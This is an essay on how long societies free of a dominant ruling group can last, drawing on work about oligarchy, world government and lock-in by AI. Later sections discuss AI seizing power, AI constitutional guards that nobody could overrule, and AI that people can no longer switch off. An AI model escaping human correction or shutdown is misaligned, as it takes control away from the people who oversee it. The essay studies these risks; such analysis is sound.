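A world without a dominant ruling group could take either of two forms. In one, nobody has authority over the rest. Small bands of hunter-gatherers come closest to this. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm compared accounts of many such bands in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) and found that their members commonly mock, ignore, abandon or even kill a man who tries to dominate them. This works only in a group small enough for everyone to know the bully. In the other form, some people govern, but the law limits what they can do and the rest can remove them. Such a world has rulers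 but no dominant ruling group, and it is a more realistic hope for eight billion people.

Restraining a leader isn't enough to prevent a small group from dominating. Venice made each new doge, its head of state, swear to a long list of restrictions, and in 1355 it beheaded one who had tried to seize power. These measures kept the doges from becoming tyrants. But from 1297 a couple of hundred families closed the city's Great Council to most newcomers, and the nobility they formed ruled for five centuries, with no way for ordinary Venetians to remove it.

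### How long is long enough?

If an order has the same chance, *p*, of breaking down every year, its chance of surviving for *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, so small differences in *p* matter a great deal over long periods.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Time it has an even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 69 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | About 690 years | 37% |
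| 0.01% | About 6,900 years | 90% |

The history of national constitutions gives some idea of how demanding these figures are. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton calculated in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that a constitution written since 1789 had an even chance of lasting 19 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of failure of about 3.6 per cent. This is a poor measure of the risk of tyranny, because countries often replace a constitution without falling under a dictator, but 0.01 per cent is still far lower.

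A free order doesn't have to survive without interruption if people can recover it. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under a dominant group, and that people living under such a group have a 4 per cent chance each year of removing it. In the long run they will be free for

4 ÷ (1 + 4) = 80%

of the time. If the chance of recovery falls to zero, the free order eventually disappears for good, even if its yearly risk is only 0.01 per cent. Countries have often recovered from tyranny, partly with help or inspiration from abroad. Caplan's fear of a world state was that it would remove both, which would reduce the chance of recovery even if the chance of breakdown stayed the same.

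### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels doubted that elected leaders stay removable for long. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied Europe's socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, to which he had belonged. He chose them because they opposed rule by a few, so if even they came to be ruled by a few, other organisations probably would too.

Michels argued that a party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything in a meeting, so it appoints full-time officials. They learn skills that most members lack, such as drafting laws and running a newspaper. They also control the party's money, its press and the agenda of its congresses. Most members are busy and glad to leave the work to them. A former worker who loses his post may have to go back to the factory, so the officials start to use the party to protect their positions. Michels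 called this tendency the "iron law of oligarchy".

Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman examined an apparent exception in *Union Democracy* (1956). The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, had kept a two-party system for about half a century, and the party in power often lost elections for the union's highest offices. They found several reasons for this. Printers earned good wages, so a defeated president could return to his trade without losing much. Many printers worked at night and spent their free time together in clubs that the union's leaders did not run, where they could learn to organise. The local unions were older than the central one and kept much of their independence.

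The printers' union shows that Michels's iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. But Lipset and his co-authors were almost as pessimistic as Michels about other organisations, because few have the union's advantages. A world authority would have hardly any of them. Its voters would be strangers to one another, and its leaders would lose a great deal by returning to private life. The easiest advantage to copy would be the union's independent locals, because countries already have their own governments, courts and armies. An authority that left these in place would face organised opposition from the start, whereas under a world state that absorbed them, opposition would have to form anew, which might not happen.

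The printers' union lost its independence in 1987, when it merged into a larger union of communications workers because computers had eliminated most typesetting jobs. A social order can therefore resist its own officials successfully and still disappear because a cheaper alternative replaces it.

### What competition could remove

Bostrom had applied a similar thought to the whole future in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He rejected the assumption that evolution tends to produce what people value. In one of his scenarios, minds that run on computers hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules that do it better. The economy becomes extremely complex, but eventually nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because those that spend time on art, humour or love lose business to those that don't. Humans may have evolved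 a taste for such things partly because talent in them helped impress partners and allies, but minds that could inspect one another directly would not need to show off.

A small difference in how much groups reinvest can greatly change their shares of wealth over time. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests nearly everything and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other spends a little more on music and holidays and grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years, the second group will be about 20,000 times as rich as when it began, but it will own less than 1 per cent of the total. It can keep living this way as long as the first group leaves it alone, but it is in trouble if both need the same land or energy, or if the first group can take what it wants.

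Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent such an outcome, for example by taxing the most ruthless competitors and subsidising activities worth preserving. A country that did this alone would fall behind. The singleton would also have to form early, because minds that no longer valued these activities would resist it once they were powerful. A singleton can be democratic, so this isn't an argument for a dominant ruling group. But if Bostrom is right, a multipolar world without binding agreements may eventually lose what its inhabitants value, even if none of them conquers the others.

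### Three ways to escape a future set by competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi warns of an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the example of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, farming spread to most of humanity without anyone choosing it for the species.

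Modern life seems to offer more choice. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes those countries less competitive. Religions and constitutions also preserve customs that may bring no advantage. He suspects this freedom could be temporary. Technology has been changing too quickly for the most competitive customs to spread everywhere before conditions change again. If progress stopped, competition would have time to eliminate the less competitive customs. He identifies three conditions that could prevent this.

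**World government.** A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but make life worse. Assadi finds the historical trend ambiguous. Societies have grown from bands into states with hundreds of millions of people, but no state has ever ruled everyone. Governments might gradually hand over their powers, or a new ideology might unexpectedly unite them. In the year 600, someone wondering who would rule the Middle East would have considered Persia and Byzantium without foreseeing the rise of Islam.

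One country might instead conquer the rest after its economy grew much faster than theirs. Assadi says that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of the world economy from about 1 per cent to 15 per cent, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. That last figure is too high. Britain's economy grew about 17-fold relative to everyone else's, and the same relative growth would take a country from 15 per cent to about 76 per cent. Its rivals would still have a quarter of the world economy and perhaps nuclear weapons, which, as Assadi notes, give even a poor country a great deal of bargaining power.

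A world government would also have to last. If one survived a million years and then split up, it would have lasted for only about a thousandth of the billion or so years that the Earth may remain habitable.

**Strong multilateral coordination.** States could agree to limit harmful competition without creating a government above them, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Assadi explains why even rational governments find this difficult. Sometimes they can't share the information they need. For example, if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack, it might help an enemy find them. Cryptographic methods might one day let it prove this without revealing anything else.

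Governments also find it hard to commit themselves to agreements. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war over some territory. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60 per cent of the land. But the land would make that country stronger, and it might then demand more. Assadi discusses a proposal for governments to deposit large sums, which they would lose if they broke an agreement. They might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the terms without waiting for orders.

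Each side would need to know that the other had not sabotaged the robot. A programming competition in 2015 suggests how hard this could be. Its organisers asked for software that appeared to check nuclear warheads honestly but secretly accepted fakes. In the winning entry, a small change in how much data the program examined let an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead. A country using it could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

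Coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. They may quarrel less over resources as they get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them. Better evidence could also settle disagreements about which policies work, and moral views might converge. Bostrom's possible singletons included a world in which everybody reached the same basic values, although such a world might have no ruler. Assadi thinks all of this is possible but sees no reason to be confident that it will happen. He is also unconvinced that advanced AI systems would cooperate easily by showing one another their code, since a system that resembles today's neural networks may not understand its own code well enough to prove what it will do.

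**Strong defensive advantage.** A group that can defend itself easily can ignore its competitors. The sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean from farmers until ships could reach them. In the very distant future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can reach another. A patient group might compete as hard as everyone else until it was safe, then pursue what it valued, if it still remembered what that was after competing for so long. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether attack or defence will eventually have the advantage. As with Buterin's defensive acceleration, a strong defence can also protect a local tyrant, so it may keep a world multipolar without making any part of it free.

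Assadi gives no probability for any of these conditions. He offers a formula for readers who have their own. If an evolutionary future is inevitable unless at least one condition holds, its chance is at least

*P*(no world government) × *P*(no strong coordination) × *P*(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have already failed. If each has an even chance of failing, the result is 12.5 per cent. Each would need about an 80 per cent chance of success to bring it below 1 per cent. The actual figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to prevent the harmful competition. Readers who expect humanity to become extinct first, or AI systems to seize power, should reduce the figure accordingly.

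The formula is a good answer to anyone who thinks humanity will automatically choose its future, but its first assumption may be wrong. Competition might happen to favour much of what people want, or many weak agreements might slow competition enough for people to change course. Two of Assadi's escapes don't require a world government, and he thinks multilateral coordination may be more promising to encourage than a world government, because a world government could become a tyranny. He admits that the line between the two isn't clear, and he can't say, for example, whether the American states formed one country or many between 1781 and 1789, when their central institutions were very weak.

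### Unions that restrain their members

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks orders of this in-between kind offer a way out of the dilemma. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he starts from two opposite dangers: that nothing stops people from attacking one another under anarchy, and that whoever stops them under hierarchy may become the attacker. He uses "negarchy" for an arrangement that prevents both, in which the members restrain one another and the centre.

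His main example is the American union from the Constitution of 1787 to the start of the Civil War in 1861. The states gave up the right to make treaties or go to war by themselves, a common court could settle their disputes, and a state that attacked its neighbour would have had to fight the others. The federal government was also weak. The Constitution divided its powers among a president, two houses of Congress and the courts. In 1860 the regular army had only about 16,000 men, while the states had their own militias and many citizens owned guns, so a president who wanted to be a dictator would have had too few soldiers.

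Deudney argues that people need such a union wherever they can easily do one another great harm. Cannon and railways enlarged the area where this was true, and nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole Earth. He therefore wants states to control these weapons through mutual restraint, without creating a world state that might keep them for itself.

The American union lasted 74 years before it broke down. A single failure suggests a yearly risk of a little over 1 per cent, though one case can't establish the figure. The immediate cause was slavery. For decades, politicians kept the numbers of slave and free states equal so that neither side could control the Senate. In 1850 California joined as a free state without a slave state to match it, and the North's population was growing faster than the South's. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without carrying any slave states. Eleven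 slave states left the union, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers.

A balance agreed when a union is founded is therefore unlikely to last if some members grow much faster than others. This would be a serious problem for a union of countries with advanced AI, because their growth rates could differ far more. The separate militias that protected the states from the central government also gave the rebels the beginnings of an army, which shows that a union's members can use the means to resist tyranny for other purposes too.

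The more basic problem is that the union had a dominant ruling group all along. In 1860 nearly four million of its people, about one in eight, were enslaved. They couldn't vote or leave, and restraints on the centre helped to protect the people who owned them. Ending slavery took a large national army and a much stronger federal government, which the design was meant to avoid. Deudney's example therefore shows that a union can prevent both war and a central dictator for a long time, but not that restraint between governments makes the people under them free. Encouragingly, though, the stronger government did not become a dictatorship, and it held a presidential election in 1864, during the Civil War.

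In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant considered how far such a union should go. He preferred a federation of free states to a universal monarchy, in which one power had absorbed all the others. He thought laws lost their force as a government expanded, and that a "soulless despotism" over the whole world would eventually collapse into anarchy. Caplan, by contrast, fears that a world tyranny would last. Kant's objection to despotism is as strong as ever, but his reason for expecting it to collapse is much weaker now that orders travel instantly rather than by horse or ship.

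Kant's federation would have no power to coerce its members. He accepted that a world republic was the rational solution, but since states refused to join one, he settled for a league that would prevent war and gradually expand. He relied on each member having a representative government, because citizens who have to fight and pay for a war are more reluctant to start one.

Alexander Wendt, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the world would move beyond a federation to a world state. He described five stages, beginning with a system of states with no common rules. In his account, two forces drive the process. Weapons become more destructive, which makes war harder to tolerate. People and states also struggle for recognition as equals, and they keep resisting any order that denies it to them. Each stage before the world state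 is unstable because it leaves somebody unrecognised or unprotected. Wendt guessed that the process would take another one or two hundred years.

Countries in his world state could keep their own armies and cultures as long as they accepted a common authority over the use of force and treated an attack on one as an attack on all. He thought such a state would be stable because it would give everyone the recognition they had struggled for.

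"Inevitable" is too strong. Frightening weapons may persuade governments to avoid war instead of merging, as happened during the Cold War. Resistance also brings recognition only if it succeeds. Enslaved Americans resisted for more than two centuries before emancipation, even though their owners needed their labour. A ruling group that needed nobody's labour and had machines to put down revolts might refuse recognition indefinitely.

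### Could AI make an order permanent?

Machines could affect how long free societies last, as well as how long tyrannies do. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examined how institutions or values could become locked in, meaning so stable that later generations can't change them. They argued that AGI could preserve very detailed goals without losing information, and could run institutions that pursued them competently. If most of the world's economic and military powers created such an institution and enabled it to defend itself, they thought it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

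Institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi, who draws on the same research, points out that an AI system need not age, and that its owners can copy it and reset it to an earlier version if its goals begin to change.

Suppose an institution relies on three copies of an AI system, and each has a 1 per cent chance every year of drifting away from its original goals. Once a year the copies compare themselves, and the majority resets any copy that has changed. The system can fail only if at least two copies drift in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03 per cent. A system with one copy has an even chance of lasting 69 years. With three copies this rises to about 2,300 years, and with five to about 70,000.

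The calculation assumes that the copies drift independently. If they all share a hidden flaw, or the same new argument persuades them all, the majority will be wrong. Even a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of such a shared failure would bring the figure back below 700 years, however many copies there were. Such a failure could easily happen if AI systems hold their values as people seem to, as a mix of habits and intuitions that new experience can alter. Nobody knows whether engineers can build powerful systems whose goals stay separate from what they learn.

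In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, the AI researcher and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak part of his argument that this century may be decisive. He calls his discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" and says no detailed technical report supported it. The 2022 report, which Riedel helped to write, filled part of this gap, but it mostly concerns what would be technically possible and leaves open how likely anyone is to build such a long-lasting institution.

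AI systems could guard plural values. They might protect a constitution that guarantees elections, free speech and a right to emigrate, and intervene only when somebody tries to abolish these guarantees. The officials Michels described couldn't gradually take over the AI systems, because the systems would have no careers to protect. This is probably the most hopeful answer to the durability problem, since it could make a free order as stable as people fear a tyranny would be.

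A locked-in constitution would also preserve its founders' mistakes. If incorruptible machines had enforced the American Constitution of 1787 exactly as written, they would have protected slavery. The founders allowed amendments, but only with the approval of three-quarters of the states. Even in today's union of fifty, the fifteen slave states of 1860 could block an amendment. Such a constitution should therefore allow later generations to correct a great deal, but each change it permits could also help someone dismantle it. The guards would have to judge which changes were corrections and which were attacks. They would need a lot of discretion, and if nobody could overrule them, they might become the dominant ruling group.

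### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anybody taking it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if AI improves slowly and no system ever tries to seize control. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores a different possibility, that AI concentrates the world economy so sharply that democratic institutions break. Carvalho considers this danger unlikely but very serious, and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

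Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has wages of her own to spend. If machines replace most workers, neither reason will necessarily hold.

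Several pressures push in this direction:

- A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't.
- A company can copy an AI system in moments, while it takes years to train a person.
- Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but few equivalent rules apply to AI.
- Students may stop learning a skill that they expect machines to take over, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

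The result could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy, like the slower-growing group in the earlier example. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

The harm also spreads from one part of society to another. People might ask their governments to protect jobs, but companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby against such protection and pay for media campaigns. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't be enough, because a perfectly obedient system could still put its owner's competitors out of business and their workers out of a job.

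The resulting world might have no dominant ruling group, and could hold elections and replace its ministers regularly, but its people would still be unable to influence their own future, which is what people object to about a dominant ruling group. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes between AI systems that dominate people, those that undermine people's power to get what they want, and those that simply come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Constitutional limits on rulers help mainly against domination.

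The process could reach governments through taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, which has less reason to please its citizens. The paper exaggerates in saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments spend a good deal on their citizens but give them little say, which is closer to what relative disempowerment would look like. The paper proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process. But a government funded by that tax would depend on AI as an oil state depends on oil. The tax would help only if voters had secured a claim to the money while they still had influence, so the paper recommends that governments pass such laws early. Norway is an encouraging case, because it was already a stable democracy when it discovered large oil reserves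 in 1969, and it has remained one.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the assumption that people would let all this happen, and objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. As people lose jobs or status, they may also strike, protest, form parties and demand new laws. They may act even before the changes they expect, just as customers who think a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls a sudden upheaval of this kind, caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, a "social singularity".

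This is a good criticism of any forecast that assumes present trends will continue unchanged. The votes against data centres in 2026 show that people do organise against AI when they dislike its effects. But Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice and resist, and concluded that resistance gets harder as people's economic power declines. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer no longer needs the strikers. Both views imply that resistance is most likely to work early. Jedlička also expects that major social conflict could accompany the spread of AI, so the correction may not be peaceful. A frightened public might support a leader who offered to control the machines in return for emergency powers.

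Change may also come more slowly than it would if people competed directly with machines. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, predicts that workers will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants, which would keep some people economically useful for a while. The study also distinguishes losing power from following a machine's advice. Deferring to a good adviser does no harm in itself, but it disempowers people if it distorts their picture of reality or leads them to act on values that aren't their own.

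People can delegate a task to a machine without losing control of it. Patients rely on surgeons, and shareholders rely on managers, but they keep some means of changing their minds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* holds that people might keep control of the things they care about even without directly controlling AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. A society that depended on AI but could still change the AI's goals or replace it would therefore not be permanently disempowered.

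People could keep the legal right to take back influence but lose the means of doing so. A parliament, for example, might still have the power to shut down an AI system but never dare to use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this might happen. Once AI runs at a pace that people can't follow, they need more AI to keep up with it. Eventually they can't switch it off, just as they couldn't switch off the electricity grid, because supply chains and armed forces would stop working too.

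Governments could preserve a real choice by keeping some people trained to run essential services, using several unrelated AI systems and regularly practising the replacement of one of them. This costs money, and a country that paid for it alone might fall behind one that didn't. Countries would therefore have to agree to share the cost, or be secure enough to ignore their rivals.
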